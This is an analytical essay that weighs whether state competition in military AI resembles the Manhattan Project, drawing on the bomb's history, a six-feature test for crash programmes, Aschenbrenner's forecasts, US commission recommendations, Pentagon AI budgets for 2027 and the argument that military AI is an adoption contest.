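# Is Military AI Competition a Manhattan Project-Style Race? The Evidence for State Crash Programmes in AI

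## What the Manhattan Project was, and what would count as its equivalent in AI

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946, with British and Canadian help. Politicians, companies and analysts now often use its name to describe competition in artificial intelligence (AI), particularly military competition. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI its top recommendation (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). The name also appears in warnings that China, or perhaps Russia, North Korea or Iran, has a large central AI programme of its own and intends to use it to leap ahead of its rivals.

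Such claims are hard to judge, partly because people use the label so loosely. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein lists calls for a Manhattan Project for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements. Most people who make these calls seem to mean large public spending, but the project of the 1940s was narrower and more unusual than that.

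### How the project began

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons could split the nucleus of uranium. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei, and an unchecked chain of splits would cause an enormous explosion. Physicists who had fled from Europe to the United States feared that Germany would build a bomb on this principle first. Albert Einstein set out the warning in a letter to President Roosevelt, who heard its contents on 11 October 1939. The government did little at first. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the US Department of Energy's official history, describes a committee, a first outlay of $6,000 in February 1940, and research in university laboratories funded mainly by private foundations.

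Work on the bomb sped up in 1941. In July a British group, the MAUD Committee, estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would be enough for a bomb, and that one could be ready in about two years. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the United States entered the war. In March 1942 Roosevelt wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, that time was "very much of the essence".

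That summer the Army Corps of Engineers took over construction and set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which had its first headquarters in New York. The first commander, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a production site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once, and nobody had the power to settle disputes between the scientists and the Army. On 17 September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole effort. Within two days Groves had moved to acquire the site and secured a higher priority for materials. A small committee with one member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office oversaw him, and a few men around the president kept control of broad policy. On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved the construction of full-scale plants.

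### Two materials, several methods, three sites

A bomb could use either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Chemists cannot separate it from the common form, uranium-238, because the two react in the same way, so engineers had to use a difference in mass of little more than 1%. Plutonium is a man-made element. A reactor (then called a "pile") turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can extract.

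Nobody knew whether uranium or plutonium would be ready first, or how best to separate the uranium. The electromagnetic method sends charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply. Gaseous diffusion repeatedly pushes uranium gas through a porous barrier, which lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. A third method used centrifuges. In May 1942 the scientific leaders could not choose among the three methods and recommended pursuing them all at once, along with the plutonium pile. In November Groves's committee dropped the centrifuge and took the rest straight to full scale without building pilot plants. The project moved so quickly that Groves told the chemical firm DuPont to start designing and building for plutonium on 1 December 1942, one day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

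Skipping the pilot stage caused setbacks. In December 1943 Groves had to shut down the first electromagnetic unit because rust and sediment had shorted its magnet coils, while construction of the gaseous diffusion plant continued without a working barrier. He responded by using partly enriched uranium from one plant as the raw material for the next. In 1944 he also added a thermal diffusion plant and gave the contractor ninety days to bring it into operation.

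The uranium plants were at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the main plutonium works were at Hanford, Washington. Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. In his Federation of American Scientists essay, Wellerstein attributes about 80% of the spending to Oak Ridge and Hanford and only 4% to Los Alamos, the site that popular accounts focus on. Building the bomb was mostly an industrial undertaking, and a modern counterpart would probably also consist more of factories and power lines than of laboratories.

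### First call on materials and labour

The War Production Board and its partner agencies rationed America's wartime factory output by giving every programme a priority rating, which manufacturers had to follow when scheduling orders. The Manhattan District's own history (1947) records that on 26 September 1942, nine days after Groves's appointment, the District gained the authority to put the exceptional AAA rating on its orders. Its general rating stayed level with that of other war construction to avoid attracting attention, but Roosevelt had personally directed that the project come before all other war programmes. The Board could also order a particular factory to move a Manhattan order up its queue. When copper for the Oak Ridge magnets ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the coils.

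The project secured labour in a similar way. In May 1944 the Under Secretary of War signed a letter, countersigned by the deputy chairman of the War Manpower Commission, that ranked the project's timely completion above "any other activity" in the country. This gave the project first claim on workers but fell well short of conscription, since people could leave and did. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, finds that monthly turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20%.

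### Cost, workforce and speed

The project cost $2.2 billion at the time. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 comparison, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, converts that to about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Other conversion methods give higher figures, and the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts the cost at $30–50 billion today. According to the same page, the B-29 bomber cost more than the bomb, at about $3 billion in 1945 dollars.

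According to the Congressional Research Service, the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in its peak year. The service gives that year as 1946, which appears to be a mistake. Monthly accounts from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, which a reader copied out beneath Wellerstein's article, show spending of $939 million in 1944 and only $281 million in 1946. The 0.4% figure fits 1944 well, because it implies a GDP of about $235 billion, which is plausible for a country that spent some $300 billion on the whole war. With the 1946 spending, the same percentage would imply a GDP of only $70 billion.

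Manhattan Project employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Turnover was high, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. A couple of thousand people worked at Los Alamos at any one time.

The first test took place in New Mexico in July 1945, about two and a half years after Roosevelt approved the plants and three and a half years after his tentative approval in January 1942. Gosling argues that no single decision created the project, since each commitment grew out of earlier ones.

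### The six-feature test

Six features set the Manhattan Project apart from government spending in general: one defined product, one authority, concentrated resources, priority over other claims, secrecy, and the aim of beating a rival. A state effort with all six is a crash programme in the strict sense. The six-feature test is to look for each one separately.

When a project has a defined product, everyone knows what counts as finished. Groves could let rival methods compete, cancel one and link the others in sequence, because they all contributed to the same bomb. He could also freeze designs that his engineers knew were imperfect. If the aim had been "leadership in nuclear science", nobody could have said which plant to build or when to stop improving it.

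By late September 1942, one man had the authority to make decisions for the Manhattan Project, which no one had in August. The scientists, the war and the president's backing were the same in both months, so the comparison is close to a natural experiment on the value of a single authority.

A state can have the resources for a programme without giving it priority, and vice versa. Britain did much of the early theoretical work but lacked the resources for a full programme while it was fighting for survival. Japan had physicists and built several cyclotrons, but its bomb research lost priority as shortages grew. When an economy is already at full capacity, a programme can get more copper or electricians only if they are diverted from other uses, however much money it has.

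Secrecy let Groves ignore ordinary politics as well as hide the work from enemies. Bush warned Roosevelt against defending the budget before a congressional committee, and the early money came from funds the president could spend at his own discretion, so costs could rise from Bush's guess of $400 million to about $2 billion with hardly any public argument. Secrecy also hid the shift in the intended target from Germany to Japan, but it did not keep out Soviet spies. Wellerstein sees secrecy as the policy that affected everything else in the project, which makes a public call for a new Manhattan Project somewhat contradictory.

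Sensible engineers accepted all this waste and risk because the aim was to beat a rival. The test depends on what the people in charge believed. Germany never came close to a bomb, but the Americans who launched the project thought they might be behind.

Berg and Ho define an AI Manhattan Project differently, as a project started by the US government that brings private AI resources together in one place and receives investment at a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme. They deliberately leave the degree of secrecy open. This definition suits their question of how large such a project could get, but it is too loose for deciding whether a foreign state already has one, because it does not require a defined product or a rival.

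Apollo comes close to meeting every part of the test except secrecy. It had a product that was easy to describe, one agency in charge, a Soviet rival, and spending that peaked at the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project's (Berg and Ho's figure of 0.8% covers all of NASA). But Congress funded it openly, and the public knew its goal. A state can therefore run something very like a crash programme without secrecy. The Congressional Research Service compares both projects with American energy research after the 1973 oil shock, which serves here as the example of an ordinary national technology strategy.

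| Feature | Manhattan Project | Apollo | US energy research after 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defined product | Atomic bomb | Moon landing and safe return | None: several goals, some in conflict |
| One authority | Groves, under a small committee | NASA | Partly: one department from 1977, but private firms decide what to adopt |
| Concentrated resources | 0.4% of GDP at peak | 0.4% of GDP at peak | 0.1% of GDP at peak, over many technologies |
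| Priority over other claims | Ahead of all war programmes | Large: two-thirds of NASA's funds in 1966 | Weak: most funding fell through the 1980s |
| Secrecy | Yes | No | No |
| Aim of beating a rival | Germany | Soviet Union | No: the threat was mainly economic |

Energy research mainly fails the criteria at the top of the table. Its managers wanted varied energy sources, commercial success and a cleaner environment, and a technology that serves one of these goals can damage another. The government was also the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas new energy technology had to attract private buyers.

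### What the counterpart in AI would look like

An AI model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data. During training, computers adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples well. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, though definitions vary. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model. It comes from specialised chips, thousands of which are housed together in data centres, large buildings that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Berg and Ho estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that training xAI's Grok 3, from 2025, took roughly twenty times as many.

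In a true counterpart to the Manhattan Project, data centres and power stations would be the equivalents of Oak Ridge and Hanford, and one official would have authority over chips that now belong to competing companies. Berg and Ho estimate that, even without new money, pooling American AI compute would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. If spending also matched the historical peak shares of GDP (0.4% was about $122 billion a year in the United States in 2025), they envisage the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2027. Those chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. The calculation assumes ample political support and is not a forecast. The US government could use the Defense Production Act to put its orders ahead of other customers'.

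It is clear whether a bomb has exploded or an astronaut has come home, but there is no agreed test of that kind for AGI. A government that announced a race to AGI would therefore still have to say what its engineers should deliver. A narrower goal, such as a model that can break into a given class of computer network by a given date, would qualify more easily as a Manhattan Project equivalent.

### Priority, spending and crash programme

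Much of the confusion about AI races comes from conflating three claims, when evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. The claim that AI is a national priority describes what leaders say they want. The claim that a state spends heavily on AI describes a budget, which may cover hundreds of unrelated projects. The claim that a state has a crash programme describes an organisation with a product to deliver, a chief, and the power to take precedence over others.

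American energy policy had the first two without the third, and no crash programme resulted. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war". Over 35 years the government spent $118 billion on energy research, in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo's $98 billion and over five times the cost of the bomb.

An analyst who looks only at the budget could also make the opposite mistake and overlook a real crash programme. At the end of 1942 the Manhattan Project had its commander, its authority over scarce materials and the president's approval for full-scale plants, but it had spent only about $16 million, according to Hewlett and Anderson.

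## The case that AI competition is, or will become, a Manhattan Project-style race

Most people who compare AI competition with the Manhattan Project are predicting a race between states, or basing a recommendation on that prediction. Few claim that a government has already built the AI equivalent of Oak Ridge. They expect very capable AI to give the state that controls it a decisive military advantage, and they expect the first state to have it to be able to stay ahead. They think rival governments will see this too, and that each will concentrate its resources on getting there first, openly or in secret.

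The argument needs every one of these steps. If AGI brought only cheaper analysis and better logistics, a state that got it a year late would miss one year of those benefits. If the advantage were enormous but rivals could copy it within months, a state would still have reason to hurry, but probably not to bet a large share of national income on it. A government has reason to act as Roosevelt's did when it believes that coming second would be almost as bad as losing the war.

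### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI systems could do the work of an AI researcher. A company could then run millions of copies day and night, and they might make a decade of progress in AI methods in a year or less. The result would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, which its owner could use for weapons research.

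Aschenbrenner drew his military comparison from the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition was perhaps twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq in technology and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He reasoned that if superintelligence packs decades of military research into a few years, a lead of a year or two could produce an equally one-sided war. He also took China seriously as a competitor because he thought it could build power stations and data centres quickly and steal the methods and finished models of American companies, whose security he considered very poor.

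From this he concluded that the American government would not leave superintelligence to start-ups. He expected attitudes in Washington to shift in around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government AGI project to exist by 2027 or 2028. The project would not have to involve formal nationalisation. Companies might join through contracts, much as aircraft makers work for the Pentagon, while a few hundred key researchers moved to a secure site.

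The forecast's deadline has not passed, and its record so far is mixed. Aschenbrenner was right that AI that helps build AI would become a national security question. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), this prospect is now central to the American debate over technology controls on China. But the companies have not merged or moved to a secure site. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his weekly newsletter, *AI #195*, that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was selling shares on the stock market while OpenAI and Google released competing models.

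The largest federal AI science effort, the Genesis Mission, also looks nothing like his project. The Energy Department leads it, and it spreads just over $5 billion across 278 research projects (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Even if the government spent all of that in one year, it would be about 4% of the $122 billion that Berg and Ho calculate for a Manhattan-scale project. Washington has so far acted more forcefully to slow China down than to build anything itself. In November 2026 the Commerce Department stopped Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres, a rule that Rhodium Group considers the biggest technology control of Trump's second term.

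### What the commission asked for

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed a new Manhattan Project as the first of its 32 recommendations. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the programme would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The commission recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and provide the funding. It also recommended that the Secretary of Defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest in the Pentagon's system for ranking orders and a close modern counterpart to Groves's AAA rating.

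Of the six features in the test, the proposal clearly had concentrated resources, priority over other claims and a rival to beat. It had no single director like Groves, since the money would go to several companies and the commission named nobody to choose among them. The intended product, AGI, was also vague, since there is no agreed test for it.

The commission proposed a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme but published little evidence that China had an AGI project of its own. *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, published by The Decoder, quotes the commission's judgement that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one technology to another, but that judgement was about emerging technologies in general. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters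 that the countries first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. This is a reason to want to be first whatever China is doing, but it is not evidence that China is racing, and analysts still dispute whether AGI is central to Beijing's strategy.

The commission does not seem to have repeated its call for an AGI project. The USCC's *Recommendations* page lists the ten key recommendations from its 2025 report. Nine are public, and none of them proposes such a project. The tenth, which concerns "advanced technology competition" with China, is in a classified annex, so it could repeat the call.

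The nearest public equivalent in 2025 was "Quantum First", a national goal of useful quantum computing by 2030 in codebreaking, drug discovery and materials science. The argument for it is very similar to the one for AGI: the first mover could gain an irreversible advantage, and China is probably hiding its best work. The commission wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build a codebreaking machine, so this is a planning assumption rather than a finding. However, a computer that can break a given cipher is a more clearly defined goal than AGI.

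By 2026 the commission had turned to chips, data and the spread of Chinese models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper published in March, repeats the commission's 2024 definition of AGI but places China's potential advantage in its factories, where widespread use of AI generates industrial data that rivals lack. The annual report followed in November. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a news summary of the report's thirty recommendations, covers measures including security checks on Chinese models and limits on chip exports, but mentions no AGI project. What the commission now writes about computing power does not fit "neck and neck" either. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, the commission found that the Chinese military was actively seeking Nvidia's best chips and that China still had a significant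 shortage of compute.

### What would make an advantage decisive

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991. Against a nuclear-armed state such as China, Russia or the United States, an advantage is decisive only if its holder could force the other side to give way without risking its own cities. Three routes to such an advantage come up repeatedly: breaking into the enemy's computers, inventing better weapons much faster, and neutralising the enemy's nuclear forces.

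The best recent support for the premise is that AI models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws during 2026. The models gained this militarily useful skill from companies' general training. A state with the strongest model could, for a while, know about flaws in its rivals' networks that nobody else had found. That gives states a reason to want the best model months before anyone else.

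To be decisive, however, a cyberattack would have to reach many well-guarded military networks at once, including some with no connection to the internet, and keep them down despite the defenders' efforts to repair them. The attacker would also need to know beforehand that the plan would work. Defenders can use similar models to find and close the same holes, and an attack that exploits a flaw tends to reveal it. Mowshowitz describes a rise in computer failures during one week of November 2026. Operators often blamed AI for overloading their systems or emergency patches for crashing them, and he is openly sceptical of their denials that attackers were involved. But if patches caused even some of the failures, defenders are already working so quickly that they sometimes crash their own systems. The 2026 gains are therefore stronger evidence for urgency than for a lasting advantage. Companies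 also made those gains without a state crash programme.

Faster weapons research would help a state only as far as it could build what its AI designed. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026), a technology investor and documentary film-maker, bases the military case largely on production. He argues that drones and AI will dominate warfare because no human staff can direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day and people react too slowly to stop an attack by ten thousand drones. He also says that AI already navigates and finds targets better than people do, and that chips are becoming cheap enough to put in every weapon.

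Ferguson names four sources of military power in this new era: drone factories, AI and its infrastructure, training data from combat, and the political ability to push all this past entrenched interests. By his figures, Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, while the Pentagon planned to reach 300,000 in total by 2027. China leads in manufacturing but is short of combat data because it has not fought a war since 1979. Ferguson thinks becoming a superpower will take investment on the scale of the Cold War nuclear arsenals. He has invested in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, which would presumably gain from such spending.

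If he is right, AI matters enormously to military power and governments will spend accordingly. But the Cold War arsenals took decades of steady production, and three of his four sources cannot come from a single breakthrough. A superintelligent AI might cut the time needed to design a new drone from months to hours, but somebody would still have to build the factory, test the drone and train the units that use it. Aschenbrenner answers that AI would go on to run robots and factories. That may happen, but construction on that scale would take time and be hard to hide, which would give a rival some chance to respond.

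Nuclear forces are the hardest obstacle. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to find and continuously track its submarines and mobile launchers, then destroy or disable nearly all of them before anyone can order a launch. Missile defences must then stop any missiles the surviving forces fire, because one submarine can destroy several cities. Aschenbrenner believed that superintelligence could manage this by tracking the quietest submarines with better sensors and sending swarms of tiny drones past defences. Nothing in physics obviously rules this out, but no government can rehearse a complete disarming strike, so its leaders would have to risk their country on a machine's prediction. Ferguson sets nuclear weapons aside when he lists the sources of military power, so his argument cannot show that AI would be decisive between nuclear powers. Even if a disarming strike would fail, a state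 that feared one might act early, for instance by sabotaging its rival's data centres.

### Whether the leader could stay ahead

The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. People who expect a lead in AI to last longer usually point to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group treats this as a spectrum. At one end, companies have long used AI to write code and tune chips. At the other, models would build their successors without human help. This "full" self-improvement does not yet exist but may be near.

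Self-improvement might matter because it could turn the same lead in time into a much larger lead in capability. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every four months for everyone, and one country is a year behind. The leader is then three doublings ahead, or eight times as capable. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, the same year's lead amounts to twelve doublings, a factor of about 4,000. The follower will still reach the same point a year later if nothing stops it, so the leader has to turn its temporary lead into a lasting advantage within that year. The premise therefore depends heavily on how quickly an advantage in software can become an advantage in the physical world.

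Both sides of this debate in Washington have commercial interests. Rhodium Group places Anthropic and many technology hawks in the camp that sees a short window in which America's lead in compute could prove decisive. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, led the other camp, which regards AI self-improvement as one more step in ordinary progress and would rather keep China dependent on American chips. To estimate how far ahead the United States could stay, Rhodium Group compares the compute installed there with all the compute Chinese firms can use.

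| American policy | US lead in compute, 2027 | US lead in 2030, if Chinese chip-making grows strongly | US lead in 2030, if it grows weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China access to American compute | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

The United States keeps a lead in every case, which supports the premise for hardware. Its lead in models is much less secure. In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models perform close to the frontier, and that much of this apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers usually do this by putting a great many questions to a rival's model and training their own on the answers. This is far cheaper than doing the original research, and it means that a leader that sells access to its best model also helps its followers.

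Perhaps the best argument for a secret state project is that outsiders cannot query a model they cannot reach. If a government kept its best model to itself, they would have to rely on espionage. But AI companies sell access to their models to help pay for their data centres, and a state that forbade those sales would have to replace that income.

### From belief to a crash programme

Claims about what rivals understand rest partly on guesswork. Ferguson writes that neither Washington nor Beijing will accept limits on AGI, particularly when Russia, India, North Korea, Israel and several companies have similar ambitions. He offers no evidence for the ambitions of those four states, and in the same essay he describes Russia as lagging badly in everything from chips to models. The US government has not settled on a view, and Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two camps is most likely.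 But Roosevelt's government took more than two years after Einstein's letter to make a serious commitment, so indecision in 2026 is weak evidence about what US policy will be in 2028.

Even leaders who accept that AI will be decisive may not want a sprint. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic holds that full self-improvement is dangerous enough to justify speed limits on AI development, and that the United States can safely slow down only if controls slow China at the same time. Under that plan, the United States would still try to win the race, but at a lower speed. A government could also accept all the premises and leave the work to its companies. Companies now build frontier models because they expect to profit from them, whereas no firm in 1942 was going to build an atomic bomb on its own.

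Aschenbrenner would reply that governments will step in to gain control, whoever is paying for AI development. It is hard to imagine any state letting a listed company control a weapon that could defeat a nuclear power, once the state's leaders believed the weapon existed. The most likely trigger would be a shock, such as the theft of a leading model or a crippling attack on a power grid. An AI project that began this way could move faster than the Manhattan Project did, because the data centres would already exist and the government could start by pooling them.

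## The case that military AI competition is a different kind of contest

Many people who study military technology think the Manhattan Project is the wrong comparison for AI, and some also reject the phrase "arms race". They generally accept that AI matters to military power, but they expect armed forces to gain from it much as they gained from engines and electricity, by working it into thousands of jobs over many years. They think a country can do that well without being first.

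### The definition of an arms race

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, borrowed a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Wallace defined an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth must come from the rivalry rather than domestic causes, and the rivals must have closely linked foreign policies and roughly comparable strength. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4–5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. Other scholars use different thresholds, or none, but they commonly require an unusually fast build-up.

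Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about rivalry and strength, but he thought AI did not meet the condition about spending. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion for AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7% of the total.

This argument has a gap, because Wallace's test is about how fast spending grows, while Scharre's figure is a share, and a small budget line can grow very quickly. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's AI request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year. That would easily pass Wallace's test if it applied to AI alone, yet the extra billion was little more than 0.1% of the defence budget. Bloomberg's figure for the year before the $800 million request was $5 billion, which shows how much these totals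 depend on what people count as AI. The share is still informative, since AI can hardly be driving up a country's military spending while it costs less than 1% of it.

In October 2025 Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI was about 1% of the US defence budget, which was "not even a priority". He said the real priority was the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter. His 1% also came from Bloomberg's work some years earlier, so it is probably the old estimate rounded up. He described the contest with China as an "adoption competition". If the best American models are six to twelve months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but the American armed forces are five or even ten years behind the frontier in using AI, that lead is worth almost nothing to them.

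### What the 2027 budget changes

The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) makes AI look like much more than a 1% item. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for $1.45 trillion, 44% more than in 2026. It wanted $350 billion of this as one-time "mandatory" money through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and the rest from regular annual funding.

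| Part of the 2027 request | Total | Regular annual funding | One-time money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole department | $1,450bn | $1,100bn | $350bn |
| AI, with joint command and control | $58.5bn (4.0%) | $12.5bn (1.1%) | $46.0bn |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0bn (3.7%) | $14.8bn (1.3%) | $39.2bn |

Most of the AI money was therefore in the part of the request that was hardest to pass, and the Republicans then lost the midterm elections. In December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said reconciliation was no longer the path, though the administration was still looking for "different vehicles" (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*).

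Senate appropriators moved almost $69 billion of the one-time request into their regular bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists munitions contracts, missile defence, F-35s and drones, which seem to account for about $61 billion of that. This would leave at most $8 billion for the $46 billion "AI Arsenal", the government-owned computing infrastructure that makes up most of the AI request.

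So Scharre's 1% is about right for the money Congress seems likely to grant. His remark about the F-35 still holds, though narrowly, because the Senate bill gives the aircraft $14 billion, against $12.5 billion of regular funding requested for AI and command systems combined. The regular funding also fits the idea of an adoption competition, with $6.8 billion for putting AI into existing equipment and routines and only $2.2 billion for research on new AI methods. The AI Arsenal fits less well because it would put a very large amount of computing power under government ownership, though the budget book describes it as infrastructure and names no single system it must produce.

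Much of the money requested for autonomous weapons has little to do with AI. The Drone Dominance programme, including counter-drone systems, accounts for $53.6 billion of the one-time request. In the breakdown in ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", meaning machines that work together. The rest would buy drones and defences against them, supply forces under attack, and pay for staff and support systems.

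Still, the Pentagon has sought much more money for autonomous warfare since Scharre's interview. Its autonomous warfare group began with $225 million, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, and the department then requested $54.6 billion for it. The Senate bill adds $3 billion, a small fraction of the request but about thirteen times the starting budget. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has said that if Congress refuses the one-time money, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones, ExecutiveGov reports. If it makes that trade, autonomous weapons will have begun to take priority over other spending, which AI in general has not.

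American military spending as a whole comes closer to Wallace's threshold than AI spending does. The department's total rose by 17% in 2026. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reports that the regular part of the 2027 request would add another 9%, while the likely new chair of the House Armed Services Committee is talking about a cap of $1 trillion. These figures imply growth of roughly 8–13% a year over the two years, before inflation. But much of the pressure to spend has causes other than an arms race. The committee's outgoing chairman, Mike Rogers, spoke of a hole in the budget "that Venezuela and Iran have created", according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026). An arms race also requires a rival whose spending is growing abnormally at the same time, which American figures cannot establish.

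### Why spreading a technology can matter more than inventing it

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads across the whole economy through many separate uses. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Michael Horowitz have both argued that the advantage from such a technology comes mainly from spreading it. Ding focuses on economies, where a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to particular factories and offices. Horowitz focuses on armed forces, which may have to reorganise and give up established ways of fighting before an invention is much use to them. The usual example is tanks, which several armies had between the world wars, with the advantage going to those that worked out how to use them.

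Scharre supports the argument with figures from the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890 national product per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7% in Russia. Germany began industrialising well after Britain, so being first was evidently not essential, and Russia gained little from inventions that were available to it. In 1790 Europe produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third. By 1900 Europe's share was 62% and China's was 6%.

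These figures also show that losing an adoption contest can be ruinous. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. But the process took about a century, and a country that started late had decades to change course, as Japan did. AI may allow less time, because it reaches many users as software over existing networks.

### From a model to a working drone unit

Drone target recognition shows why adapting AI for military use takes time. Suppose an army wants small attack drones that can recognise a tank and keep following it after the enemy has jammed the radio link to the pilot. Its engineers can easily download a basic model that recognises objects in everyday photographs, but the model's training data probably includes few images of tanks from above and hardly any of tanks under netting or through a cheap thermal camera. AI systems often do badly in situations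 unlike their training data, as Scharre told Rodriguez. The army therefore needs thousands of images from its own drones, and people who can label them correctly.

Engineers then shrink the model until it runs on a chip light and cheap enough for a single-use drone, usually losing some accuracy. Testers must find out how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank and whether a painted decoy fools it. Testing is slow, and armed forces have suffered for rushing it. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

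The next step is manufacturing the drones. Unreliable hardware and supply bottlenecks delayed Replicator, an earlier Pentagon drone programme, according to The Cipher Brief. Drone Dominance began in December 2025 with a plan to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or less than $3,000 each. At that price, the camera and chip have to be cheap, so engineers may need to shrink the model again.

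The drones then reach a unit, whose commanders need rules on when a drone may strike without a person's approval. The soldiers need practice, spare batteries and somebody who can fix the software. The US Army has created a robotics specialism for warrant officers, partly so that people with these skills stay and teach others. Once the drones are in combat, the enemy will change its camouflage and jamming, so the engineers will need new images and have to repeat much of the work.

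Suppose one army gets the best recognition model and needs five years to put it into service. A second army gets an equally good model a year later but needs only two years. The second army has working units two years before the first, even though it lost the race to invent the model.

The adoption argument fits drones well because they are physical objects. But a hacking tool needs no factory, and its users may be a few dozen specialists who already work with the newest software. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare. A lead of a few months could matter there, even if it meant little to an infantry brigade.

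Scharre also worries that fast adoption could lead to an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates more decisions because the other has, until people can no longer control the fighting. He borrows the phrase from biology, where predator and prey may both become faster without either gaining an advantage. Automated trading creates a similar problem on stock exchanges, but a regulator can halt the market when prices fall too fast, whereas no authority can halt a war.

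### Where the comparison with the bomb breaks down

AI has no single product comparable to the Manhattan Project's bomb. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) notes that people in earlier arms races could count battleships or missiles to see who was ahead, whereas AI has so many statistics that a careful selection will support almost any story. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (c. 2019), Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which companies built piecemeal and governments regulated later. They accept that a narrow system, such as one for missile guidance, can have a clear test of success. But a country building such systems has many separate projects to judge one at a time.

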